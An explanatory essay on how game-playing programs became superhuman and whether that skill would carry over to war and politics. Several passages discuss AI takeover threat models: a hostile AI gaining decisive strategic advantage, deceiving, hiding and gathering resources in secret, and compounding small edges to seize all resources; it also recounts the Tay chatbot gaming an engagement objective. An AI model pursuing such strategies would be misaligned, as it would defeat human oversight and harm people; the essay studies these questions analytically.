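# Does superhuman game play depend on perfect simulators, fixed rules and clear rewards?

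## How programs learn to beat the best human players

Game playing is one of the oldest areas of artificial intelligence research, and the one in which programs have most clearly surpassed people. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that experts had thought even grandmaster-level Go was at least ten years away. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. Programs have also beaten professionals at poker.

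These victories matter to a dispute over whether a more capable program could outplay generals and statesmen. One side thinks that beating every human at Go suggests it might. The other side holds that the programs learned Go under conditions that war and politics do not offer. Understanding those conditions requires knowing what a game is in the technical sense and how a program gets better at one.

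### What a game is

A game without hidden information has a short formal definition, which Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, gives as a list of parts:

- a set of players;
- a set S of states, the situations that can arise;
- a subset Z of terminal states, in which the game is over;
- for every other state s, the player whose turn it is and the set A(s) of legal actions;
- a function c(s, a), which gives the state that follows when the player takes action a in state s;
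- a payoff Rᵢ(z) for each player i in each terminal state z.

In noughts and crosses, the players are X and O. A state is a pattern of marks on the nine squares, the legal actions are the empty squares, and c(s, a) is the pattern s with a mark added in square a. The game ends when somebody has three in a row or the board is full. The winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a draw gives both players 0. Games with dice or shuffled cards fit the same scheme if we add a "chance" player that picks actions with fixed probabilities.

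Card games need one more part because the players do not see the whole state. *Learning to Play Imperfect-Information Games by Imitating an Oracle Planner* (2020) uses an observation function Oᵢ(s), which gives what player i sees in state s. A game has imperfect information when some player's view leaves out something relevant, such as an opponent's cards. Schmid illustrates this with two variants of chess, one where shaded squares hide the opponent's pieces and another where both sides move at the same time. Players then have to reason about every position that fits what they have seen.

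A policy is the rule a player uses to choose an action in each situation. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto defines it as a function that gives each possible action a probability in each state. The probabilities matter most when players have imperfect information. A player who always opens with rock in rock-paper-scissors is easy to beat, so good play has to be random, whereas chess always has a best policy that involves no chance.

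"Best" has an exact meaning when there are two players and one player's gain is the other's loss, which theorists call a zero-sum game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in such games

max over π₁ of min over π₂ of R₁(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of R₁(π₁, π₂),

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies and R₁ is the first player's average payoff. The most that player 1 can secure against the worst possible opponent equals the least to which player 2 can hold player 1. Best play therefore exists whoever happens to sit opposite, and a player who has found it, and who takes each side equally often, cannot lose on average. Schmid notes that with three or more players this guarantee disappears.

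### A small example

A simulator is a program that computes c(s, a), the situation that follows when action a is taken in situation s. A beginner can write one for noughts and crosses in a few lines, and it will be exact, meaning that its results always match those of the real game. An episode is one complete run from the empty board to the result. The reward is the number at the end, 1, 0 or −1, which measures how well a learning program did.

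Suppose X is to move in this position, where the numbers mark the empty squares:

```
X | 1 | O
O | O | X
2 | X | 3
```

X can choose by tree search, which means looking ahead through possible moves and replies. Here the tree is small enough to search completely, because X has three moves, O has two replies to each, and after that at most one move remains.

| X plays | Result for X after each reply by O | Worst case | Average if O replies at random |
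|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O on 2: −1; O on 3: 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | O on 1: +1; O on 3: 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 3 | O on 1: +1; O on 2: −1 | −1 | 0 |

Square 2 is the right move because it blocks O's diagonal and guarantees at least a draw. Choosing a move by the worst-case column is the classical method, called minimax. To fill in the table, the program has to play out six lines from the same position, going back each time to try another. Returning to an earlier situation like this is called a reset, and a program can do it freely.

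The last two columns contain values, which are predictions of the final result from a given situation. They differ because a value depends on how both players will play from there. Minimax assumes a perfect opponent, and the teaching page *Tic-Tac-Toe* lists as a drawback that it plays the same way against every opponent. All nine opening moves in noughts and crosses lead to a draw under perfect play, so minimax rates them equal. But if X opens in a corner, O's only safe reply is the centre, which gives X a better chance of beating a careless opponent. A program that learned its values from experience could learn this advantage.

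### Games too large to finish

A chess program searching from the opening cannot reach the end of the game, so it stops after some number of moves and uses a value estimate, its prediction of the final result, in place of the result itself. Plaat describes the whole tradition of chess programs as combining a search function with an evaluation function that scores each position. Alan Turing's 1950 chess procedure looked two moves ahead. Stockfish, which won the 2016 computer chess championship, used the same basic design but examined tens of millions of positions a second. Its evaluation function added up weighted features that people had written by hand, including material, pawn structure and king safety.

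Arthur Samuel's checkers program had already used self-play to improve its evaluation function in 1959. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Reinforcement learning is the wider family of methods in which a program adjusts its policy to obtain more reward. Self-play suits it well because the learner never runs out of opponents, and they get stronger as it does.

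### One training cycle of AlphaZero

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, combined self-play with tree search and a neural network, a large formula whose numerical weights change in training. They write the network as

(p, v) = f_θ(s).

The network takes a position s and returns p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of the position's value. The probabilities serve as a quick first policy. The network's weights, θ, start out random, so p and v are useless at first.

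Each cycle starts with the network proposing moves for the current position, which a search then tests. For every move in training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulated lines of play through a tree of possible moves. At each step, the search favours moves that have had few visits, that the network rates as probable, and that led to good positions in earlier lines. At the end of each line, the network estimates the value of the position it has reached, and this estimate is added to the running average for every move in that line. The search visits moves more often if they keep leading to good positions. After 800 lines, each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in a new set, π.

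The search probabilities π are usually better than the raw proposal p because they account for what happens several moves later. AlphaZero picks its move at random in proportion to π, with some noise added so that it also tries moves it would otherwise neglect. The same network then plays the other side, and so on until the game ends. The rules score the final position as z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.

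The program now has, for each position in the game, what the network said, what the search preferred and how the game came out. Training changes the weights so as to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared difference between the predicted and actual results. The second is large when the network gives low probability to moves that the search gave high probability. The third, in which c is a constant, keeps the weights small.

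In an invented example using the noughts-and-crosses position, the untrained network gives each of the three empty squares a probability of 1/3 and predicts v = 0.2. The search makes 5% of its visits to square 1, 87.5% to square 2 and 7.5% to square 3, and the game ends in a draw, so z = 0. The first term is 0.04 and the second is about 1.10. If training made p match these visit shares, the second term would fall to about 0.46, and the network would propose square 2 without searching. The next search would start from that better proposal and could use its 800 lines on harder questions.

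AlphaZero uses the improved weights immediately in its next games. In AlphaGo Zero, its immediate predecessor, a new network generated self-play games only after that network had beaten the previous best by a margin of 55%. AlphaZero has no such test and updates a single network continually over tens of millions of games.

A program can improve from random play without a teacher because even a random game ends in a real checkmate or draw. Positions close to the end are the easiest to value correctly, since the search can reach the result itself. Once the network values those positions well, a search from a few moves earlier can rely on its values, and accurate evaluation can spread backwards towards the opening.

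The program uses the rules at several points in this cycle. They determine how it encodes the board and the moves, and it uses them to remove illegal moves from the network's proposals. During search, it also uses them to work out the position after each move, check whether the game is over, and score any finished game that a line reaches. The search still uses the rules in match play, after training has ended (a later program, MuZero, searches with a learned model instead). The program uses a game's result only when a line of search reaches the end of a game and when z enters the training formula. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero no human games and no table of piece values, but they did make a few practical choices, such as declaring a draw in chess and shogi games that ran too long.

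### What "superhuman" means

A superhuman program is reliably better than the best human players. "Human-level" and "expert-level" are weaker claims. Silver and colleagues mention three chess programs that fit these weaker descriptions. KnightCap reached the level of a human master, Giraffe played at a level comparable to that of international masters, and DeepChess played like a strong grandmaster, which does not imply that it was better than the world champion.

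Showing that a program can reliably beat the best human players takes more than a few games. AlphaGo's 4–1 win against Lee Sedol was historic, but five games is a small sample. If two players were exactly equal, a given one would still win at least four games out of five nearly 19% of the time. AlphaGo's 2017 victory over another champion, Ke Jie, strengthened the case. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) strengthened it further in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, where they reported that AlphaGo Zero had beaten the earlier, champion-defeating AlphaGo by 100 games to 0.

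The evidence for AlphaZero's strength comes from matches against other programs. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the longer account that Silver, Hubert and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2018, reports 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, of which AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 world champion program in shogi, and 61% against AlphaGo Zero. In chess it examined only about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, because its network steered the search towards promising moves.

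It is safe to infer that a chess program that beats Stockfish would also beat every human, because programs had been pulling away from people for twenty years. In principle, this kind of inference can fail. Zhang and colleagues describe games in which one policy beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats or draws with the first, as in rock, paper and scissors. A superhuman program beats the strongest people available, but it may not be perfect, and an unusual style of play might still expose a weakness.

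### Three supports

AlphaZero's way of learning relies on exact simulation, fixed rules and clear rewards. The simulation is exact because the program can compute the position that any legal move, from any position, would produce in the real game. The rules are fixed because the legal moves and their consequences stay the same from the first training game to the last match, and neither player can change them. The reward is clear because every game ends in a result that a program can work out from the rules and that the players cannot dispute.

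## The argument that game skill will not carry over to real conflict

Some people who expect AI to overpower humanity use chess programs to illustrate their point. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for years that a superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In his 2023 essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he likened humanity facing a hostile superhuman AI to a 10-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15. The journalist Timothy Lee finds similar reasoning in the work of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Lee's article *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in Understanding AI, Bostrom predicts that AI will far surpass the best humans at other cognitive tasks, much as it has at chess.

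The inference is that because machines decisively beat people at strategy games, and war and politics are also contests of strategy, a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any person at nearly everything) would decisively beat people there too.

Bostrom calls what such an AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to overcome all opposition. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* equates it with the ability to achieve complete world domination, and notes that it depends on the actor's situation, since a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the winner may have to be safe from every later attack. An AI could be a better general than anyone alive and still fall well short of a decisive strategic advantage.

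Chess also gives both sides equal armies, which a new AI could not count on. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* roughly estimates how much that matters. It puts AlphaZero at about 3500 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, and a pawn at about 200 points. Without its queen, AlphaZero would drop to around 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it reliably. (A gap of 1,000 points gives the weaker side an expected score of about 0.3%.) This extrapolates from the value of a pawn and is no substitute for actual matches, but it does show that the usual game record covers only even fights. Other differences between chess and war can favour the AI. In the discussion of *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, one commenter replied that a clever but weak actor in the real world would avoid the unfair fight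 and instead make alliances, deceive, hide and gather resources in secret, none of which has an equivalent in chess.

It is also unclear how much the people being criticized rely on chess. A Lawfare review of the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quotes them using Stockfish to explain what it means for a machine to "want" something, which is a point about goals, not war. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both men work, predicts that strong AIs will fall well outside the human range of ability, partly because engineers can enlarge an AI more easily than nature could enlarge the human head. Someone who holds that view for those reasons could drop the chess comparison without changing much else in their argument.

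### The simulator objection

The simulator objection is the argument that game skill rests on exact simulation, fixed rules and clear rewards, which real conflict lacks. Critics seldom write it out in full. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Programs became superhuman at games by practising in an exact simulator, under fixed rules, for a clear reward.
2. They could not have become superhuman without these supports.
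3. War and politics offer none of them.
4. Nothing that war and politics do offer can take their place.
5. Conflict is so unpredictable that even a perfect strategist would do little better than a competent one.

AlphaZero's design supports the first premise, and researchers made the point within months of the program's appearance. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise easily, because "games are a very, very unusual thing." Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, said that all the famous results came from settings that a computer can simulate perfectly. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote of a "huge difference" between a true model of an environment and one that a program has estimated, especially where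 reality is complex. None of the three gave a figure for how much skill a program loses by practising in an imperfect model, and the second and fourth premises depend on that figure.

Rewards cause trouble outside games even when a program can compute them. Quanta Magazine gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 with the objective of engaging people. According to Domingos, racist insults turned out to be the best way to do that, and Tay was offline in less than a day. In war, even the final result is a poor measure of the decisions that led to it. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College's press, points out that a failed plan may have been the best one available, while a successful plan may rest on spurious correlations. The result of a single chess game is also a poor measure, since the winner may have blundered along the way,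 but AlphaZero played enough games for such errors to average out, whereas a general has only a handful of wars to learn from.

Critics use these premises to support three conclusions, which are easy to run together:

- **The game record is weak evidence about conflict.** This needs only premises 1 to 3.
- **Nobody can train a superhuman strategist by these methods.** This needs premise 4 as well, because a good enough substitute for the missing supports would make the training possible.
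- **Even a perfect strategist would gain little.** This needs only premise 5. It would survive the discovery of a way to train such a strategist.

### What the game record is worth as evidence

An observation is evidence for a claim to the extent that we would be more likely to see it if the claim were true than if it were false. Let D be the claim that a far more capable AI would dominate real conflict. Then

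odds of D after seeing the record = odds of D before × P(record | D) / P(record | not D).

If AlphaZero won because it had an exact simulator, it would have won whether or not D is true, so the last fraction is close to 1. Someone who gave D a 30% chance before AlphaZero should then still give it about 30% afterwards. If the fraction were 1.2, the chance would rise to 34%.

By the same arithmetic, a fraction of 1 leaves the estimate at 30%, and nothing in this version of the objection lowers it to 5%. A lack of evidence for dominance counts against it only if we should expect to have that evidence by now, and nobody has yet put a superhuman strategist in charge of a war. Lowering the estimate would take different evidence, such as highly capable systems losing real contests they should have won.

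Two findings would undermine the claim that superhuman game play is weak evidence of skill in real conflict. One is that programs stay superhuman as engineers remove the perfect simulators, fixed rules and clear rewards, which would show that their skill didn't depend on them. The other is that better game players, whether programs or people, also do better in real conflicts.

### Whether anyone could train a strategist this way

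Lee imagines Xi Jinping asking an AI for the best strategy for invading Taiwan. China could model the Taiwan Strait and run digital wargames in it, but no computer could simulate the actions of millions of soldiers and civilians in several countries. Even with unlimited computing power, the program would need to know how many troops Taiwan has and where they are, and whether Taiwan or its allies have weapons that China doesn't know about. It would also need to know the state of morale on each side and whether the American public would support intervention. Lee writes that an AI cannot deduce these facts from first principles. China also can't hold "practice invasions" to check its simulator against reality, as the driverless-car company Waymo can with its records of real driving. A chess game on a screen is a real chess game, but conquering a simulated Taiwan is a different problem from conquering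 the real one, and probably an easier one.

Lee was answering a reader, Isaac King, who had argued that the real world also follows simple deterministic rules, those of physics, and differs from chess mainly in the number of possible moves. King thought one could simulate the physical world and train a network on the results. Lee agrees for small mechanical tasks, such as the robot hand that OpenAI trained in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube. For larger tasks, he thinks the approach is circular. Engineers must know how rockets fail to decide which details a simulator can safely leave out, and if they knew that, they could fix the rocket.

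The argument is strong against a program that practises in one detailed but mistaken simulation, and weaker against a planner that trains on thousands of different simulated invasions. Each invasion uses a different guess about troops, weapons and morale, and the planner looks for a plan that does well in most of them. It needs only a range of guesses that includes something close to the truth. A poker program deals with hidden cards in a similar way, but it has a complete list of the possible hands and the probability of each, and nobody has such a list for weapons that Taiwan has kept secret. Lee expects AI to improve military wargames, perhaps a great deal, but he doubts that self-play in a simulated world can take a program far beyond human performance.

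In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that late rewards can make learning difficult. If a program gets feedback only after H steps, and each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, its chance of getting any useful signal may fall exponentially with H. If the risk is 5% at each step, about 60% of attempts survive ten steps, 0.6% survive a hundred, and practically none survive a thousand. Barak and Edelman say AlphaZero avoided this problem partly because chess allows so few legal moves and partly because a program can reset to an earlier position. Useful feedback along the way would reduce the problem, but someone has to decide what counts as progress partway through a war.

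Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen (2023), two scholars of international relations, think all this gives AI too much credit. In *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, they argue that command in war requires abduction, that machine learning is inductive, and that neither more data nor more computing power can turn one into the other. Induction goes from many observed cases to a general pattern. Abduction, or inference to the best explanation, goes from a few facts to whatever would best explain them. Suppose an enemy's radios go silent. Using induction, a commander might note that silence came before a retreat in 70% of past cases. Using abduction, the commander would look for the reason the radios went silent this time, which might be something that has never happened before. Hunter and Bowen agree with two other writers that "AlphaGo ain't warfare, and it ain't strategy," but call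 their argument not pessimistic enough because it still allows AI some tactical sense.

*Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, independently supports the first half of this argument by making its own case for abductive reasoning in intelligence work. But soldiers have never agreed on how far war resists calculation. The review *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security* contrasts the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who saw tactics as closer to an art, with Antoine-Henri Jomini, who leaned towards a science of probabilities. It places German doctrine in Clausewitz's tradition and American doctrine in Jomini's. Hunter and Bowen draw heavily on Clausewitz. In *Strategic Theory and the Logic of Computational Modeling*, Elkus (2015) accepted that earlier attempts to model strategy on computers had failed, but blamed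 their assumptions and thought that different assumptions might work.

The second half of the argument is more doubtful. Learning from many examples does not determine what a system can do afterwards. People also learn from experience, and then come up with explanations for things they have never seen. Hunter and Bowen restrict their case to "narrow" AI and set general AI aside as science fiction, so they do not directly address general reasoning models, the large language models that developers now train to work through problems in many fields. They also treat undecidability as the biggest hurdle. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every instance correctly, and they cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering can produce positions of this kind. But human players cannot solve those positions either. If undecidability ruled out an AI general, it would also rule out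 human generals, and a commander only has to decide better than the opponent.

One clear case would refute the conclusion that game skill cannot carry over to real conflict. A program would have to learn in an imperfect model of conflict and then reliably beat strong human commanders outside that model, for example in exercises designed by people who had no part in its training.

### Whether a perfect strategist would gain much

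Barak and Edelman's main argument would apply even to an AI that was a superb strategist. They distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing software, from long-term ones, such as a company's strategy for the next decade. Other people can judge a bridge design on its merits as soon as it is finished, but nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. Winning a game of chess is a short-term goal in this sense.

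According to this argument, skill at processing information helps less and less the further ahead one looks. Forecasting errors grow until no method does better than a simple rule of thumb, and beyond that point extra intelligence gives no advantage. In weather forecasting, for example, elaborate numerical models do well over days to weeks but have little advantage over simpler methods after that.

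A small calculation shows why the returns might fall so fast. Suppose the errors in a forecast double every month. A forecast that starts with error e and becomes useless at error E lasts log₂(E/e) months. A rival whose information is 1,000 times more precise can then forecast only about ten months further ahead, since 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. Errors may not grow this steadily in real conflicts, which Barak and Edelman call chaotic in the loose sense that small differences at the start can lead to very different results.

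Barak and Edelman illustrate the point with two firms, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They expect the second to have little advantage, if any. An AI chief executive with a superhuman plan might have no short explanation for it, as when a chess program gives up its queen and the only justification is an enormous tree of moves and replies. The board would have to follow the plan blindly. An essay in War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and foreign affairs, also expects AI strategy to be hard to explain, but argues that commanders will have to manage without a full explanation as AI becomes more astute. That advice makes sense only if the elaborate plans work, and Barak and Edelman deny that they do.

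In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on his joint work with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reaches a similar position by asking what limits people at different tasks. In chess the limit is computation, which machines have in abundance. In writing, he thinks, the limit is intrinsic to the task, and in medical research it is missing knowledge. "Most tasks aren't like chess," he concludes. That may be true, but it doesn't settle the case of war, which involves all three limits. Scheduling supplies for an army is largely a matter of computation, finding out what an enemy intends is a matter of knowledge, and nobody has measured how much each contributes to victory.

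The most direct evidence against the claim that a perfect strategist would gain little would be a record of people winning more often than luck and resources can explain, over many campaigns and against stronger opponents. Such a record would show that strategic skill helps even when nobody can see far ahead.

Other replies need no such record. One is that an advantage does not have to come from long-range prediction. A commenter on *Generalisation isn't actually that important* mentions chess puzzles a couple of hundred moves deep that people can solve, because every move is forced, while programs have too many branches to search. Stockfish also has trouble with fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. It still beats every human, because such positions are rare and it makes fewer mistakes in all the others. An AI in a conflict might likewise win by reacting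 faster and making fewer mistakes, or by inventing better weapons. Bostrom lists hacking and technology research among the abilities that could make an AI powerful, and Barak and Edelman agree that AI may excel at both.

Their answer is that people will have the same tools. They imagine an AI with long-term goals facing humans who have strong short-term AI systems of their own. The disagreement is therefore about whether the humans' tools would be about as good as the AI's, and whether the humans could trust them. One reader of their essay objected that an AI needs only a single winning strategy, so they would have to show that every possible strategy fails. That asks too much, because the AI would have to recognise the winning strategy before trying it, which is difficult for the reasons they give.

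A small edge can also compound. Suppose two sides hold 100 units of resources between them and fight over one unit at a time until one side has everything. If the AI starts with *a* units and wins each contest with probability *p*, its chance of ending up with everything is

(1 − rᵃ) / (1 − r¹⁰⁰), where r = (1 − p)/p,

or simply a/100 when the sides are evenly matched. Mathematicians know this as the gambler's ruin problem.

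| AI's chance of winning each contest | Chance of taking everything, starting with 50 units | Starting with 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 51% | 88% | 18% |
| 55% | over 99.9% | 63% |

An actor with a twentieth of the resources and an edge of five percentage points in each contest has a better than even chance of taking all of the resources, even though the edge would be hard to notice in any one contest. This requires no long-range planning, so it could happen even if Barak and Edelman are right about the limits of prediction.

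The model's assumptions favor the AI in several ways. It assumes that the contests are independent, that the edge never shrinks, that the losing side neither learns nor finds allies, and that the weaker side can keep the stakes small. If everything depends on one battle, the edge has no chance to compound, and the AI's chance of winning is only 55%. Compounding is therefore more plausible in commerce or hacking, where there are thousands of small contests, than in a nuclear war. The result is also very sensitive to the size of the edge. If the defenders' own AI systems cut the actor's chance of winning each contest from 55% to 51%, its chance of taking everything from a start of five units falls from 63% to 18%.

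## What an exact simulator provides

A simulator does four jobs for a program like AlphaZero. It supplies practice games, shows during play where a move would lead, lets the program go back and try something else, and lets developers measure progress without risking anything. Without a simulator, some of these are easier to replace than others.

### Practice games without limit

AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself in about 40 days of training, according to Silver and colleagues. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that also trained by playing itself, in an online war game with several thousand active players. Two armies start in hidden places on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares. Captured territory produces more soldiers, players see only their own squares and the ones next to them, and whoever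 captures the other side's base wins. Both sides move at the same time, every half second.

The agent is a network with about 15 million weights. It started from random play, copied no human games, and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It trained for seven days on four GPUs (the chips that do most AI training). The researchers then entered it in the game's public one-on-one ladder for two months, and it came first in all ten weekly rankings. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, by 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu, who shares the highest human rating, by 32 to 18.

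The agent's 50 games against shimatetsu are only just enough to rule out an even match, but its whole record is convincing evidence that it is superhuman. It won 82% of its ladder games against humans, and 70% of those against players rated 100 or above, though strong players still beat it fairly often.

The simulator behind this runs up to 262,144 games at once on a single GPU and computes as many as 42.8 million turns a second. It is also exact. When Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked games in it, its board matched the real game's after each of 3.9 million turns.

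We can convert the training into human playing time. Before each update, the agent played 512 turns in each of 512 parallel games on each of the four GPUs, and the version on the ladder had gone through 38,000 updates:

512 × 512 × 4 × 38,000 ≈ 39.8 billion turns.

At half a second per turn, that is about 630 years of non-stop play, or 1,900 years at eight hours a day. These figures count each game once, although the network learned from both players' sides. The agent had far more practice than the skill requires, since Mithraaaa won 67 games against it after practising for only a small part of one lifetime.

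At the simulator's top speed, one GPU could compute all those turns in about 15 minutes. Training took a week because the network also had to choose every move and learn from the results. An older simulator of the same game computed about 8,800 turns a second on a 64-thread machine and would have needed 52 days for the turns alone. A faster simulator therefore helps a great deal until simulation takes up only a small share of training time, after which more speed makes very little difference.

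A program that cannot practise has to learn from records of human play. Silver and colleagues tested this approach by training a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict human experts' moves. It became better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professional moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting from random play. The researchers suggest that human data may limit how well a program can play.

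### Looking ahead during play

Silver and colleagues also measured how much AlphaGo Zero gains from tree search during play. They entered the network in a tournament without search, where it played whichever move it gave the highest probability.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| The AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015 | 3,144 |
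| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Against a lead of 2,130 points, the bare network would win roughly one game in 200,000, although nobody plays enough games to check this. Without lookahead, a program far stronger than any human becomes slightly weaker than the one that beat Fan Hui. This comparison understates the simulator's contribution, because the network had learned its moves by imitating searches during training.

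The Generals.io agent does not search. Its network picks a move in about 32 milliseconds on a laptop, and the agent plays it. So although lookahead helps a great deal in Go, a program can become superhuman at some games without it. An agent that learns this way needs the simulator only during training, and could afterwards act where it has none.

### Going back

A program can reset an exact simulator to try two moves from the same position and compare what follows. A general who attacks at dawn and loses can't replay the battle to find out whether waiting would have won it.

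A simulator can also start a game from any position. On a full-sized Generals.io map the two bases are at least 17 steps apart, and a network making random moves hardly ever captures one, so it has almost no wins or losses to learn from. Straka and colleagues began with the bases two to six steps apart and widened the distance each time the agent won at least 60% of test games against a random opponent.

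This is a practical answer to the problem of delayed reward that Barak and Edelman raise. If each step carries a 1% risk of a dead end, the share of attempts that survive is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% after 100 steps, and 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004% after 1,000 steps.

If each step has a 99% chance of success, about one 1,000-step attempt in 23,000 gets through. Without resets, getting through k steps in a row takes (0.99⁻ᵏ − 1)/0.01 steps on average, including failed attempts. Resets greatly reduce this number, because a program that can save its position along the way and return to it after a dead end only has to get through the stretch since the last save.

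| Where the program resumes after a dead end | Average steps needed to complete 1,000 |
|---|---|
| At the start | 2.3 million |
| At a save made every 100 steps | 1,730 |
| One step back | 1,010 |

The table is based on the assumption that the program detects a dead end as soon as it enters one. Often it cannot, because a lost position may not look lost for another forty moves. Value estimates help. If the network rates a position at +0.3 before a move and −0.2 after it, the program can lower its rating of the move immediately, without playing to the end. But a network learns to make good estimates from games that did reach the end, so this works only after the program has completed many games.

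Developers can also write intermediate rewards by hand. Straka and colleagues gave some experimental agents extra reward for leading in soldiers and land. After 24 hours of training, these agents were about 150 Elo points ahead of agents that learned only from wins and losses, and after 48 hours they were about 90 ahead. The extra reward saved time, but the final agent learned without it, even though its practice games averaged about 730 turns.

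Barak and Edelman calculate that fewer than one attempt in a thousand would survive that long at a 1% risk per turn. Self-play avoids this problem because when one player reaches a dead end, the other wins, so the game still produces a result and the network learns from both sides. Their calculation fits a lone actor pursuing a long project better than a contest between two copies of a program, though it may also fit a war that ruins both sides. Barak and Edelman infer that developers will instead train some powerful systems on short-term rewards, as they already do when training language models to predict the next word.

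### Measuring progress safely

Most improvements to a program are small and therefore hard to detect. The margin of error on a measured win rate is about ten percentage points either way after 100 games and one point after 10,000.

Straka and colleagues tested whether their agent would learn faster if it skipped the less informative part of its training data. They saved 120 versions of the agent from runs with different settings and had every pair play 256 games, more than 1.8 million in total. The versions that skipped data were 150 to 250 Elo points stronger after the same training time. On the public ladder, the agent played only 1,147 rated games in two months. At that rate, the same comparison would have taken centuries.

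A weak version also does no harm when it loses in a simulator. Developers without a simulator must either risk real losses or test on something else. An army can try a plan in an exercise or a combat model, but the result is only as accurate as the exercise or model.

### Simulators that are only roughly right

Many tasks have useful but inexact simulators. A program trained in one may learn tricks that work only there, and then perform worse on the real task. Engineers call the difference between simulation and reality the reality gap, and drone racing is a good test of how well they can close it. Pilots use an onboard camera to steer small drones through a series of gates at over 100 km/h, and the airflow at those speeds is very hard to model.

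In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained a drone called Swift in simulation, then flew it around the real track while external cameras recorded its exact position. The recordings showed that the drone did not move quite as the simulator predicted, and that its own position estimate differed from its true position. They built both errors into the simulator and trained the drone further.

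Swift then raced three human champions, who had practised on the track for a week. It won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper, and it set the fastest time by half a second. Winning 15 of 25 races is champion-level but doesn't show that Swift was better than the champions, since an equally skilled pilot would win at least that many about 21% of the time. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, against 220 for an expert human, but it had no training in recovering from a crash, and a change in the lighting could make it fail.

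Practice in such a simulator can take very little time and computing power. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) reports a racing policy that trained for ten minutes on an ordinary workstation and then beat the same three pilots in time trials, although external cameras gave it near-perfect position data.

Another way to close the gap between simulation and reality is to train on many simulators that are inaccurate in different ways. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) varied the simulated drone's motor strength, drag and other properties, most of them by 30% to 50%. On the fastest lap, some measured forces went outside the range on which they had tested the policy, but the drone still finished.

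Their drone won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, on a track the organisers had built and without external cameras. It beat three human world champions in a knockout, and its best time was 16.56 seconds, compared with 19.14 seconds for the fastest human in those rounds. The races were less decisive than the times, because none of the three champions recorded a finishing time against it, and in the final the drone didn't either. Two other AI teams failed to finish against human pilots and were eliminated.

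The simulator predicted the lap times closely but predicted crashes poorly, because it did not properly model the mistakes that the drone's vision system makes. A simulated success rate can therefore be wrong even when the simulator accurately predicts how well a plan goes when it works.

### Driverless cars

Waymo has used simulation on a far larger scale. By 2021, according to Lee's article in Understanding AI, its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. The simulated total was about 25,000 times what a typical American drives in a lifetime. Lee acknowledged that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than the average driver, but he thought the software fell short of superhuman because it got confused by unusual traffic and had trouble following directions from police officers. He argued that simulating an officer directing traffic would require simulating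 the officer's brain as well as his body.

Waymo has since reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June 2026. Its cars had 0.01 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles, 95% fewer than the 0.21 for human drivers over comparable routes. That works out at about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

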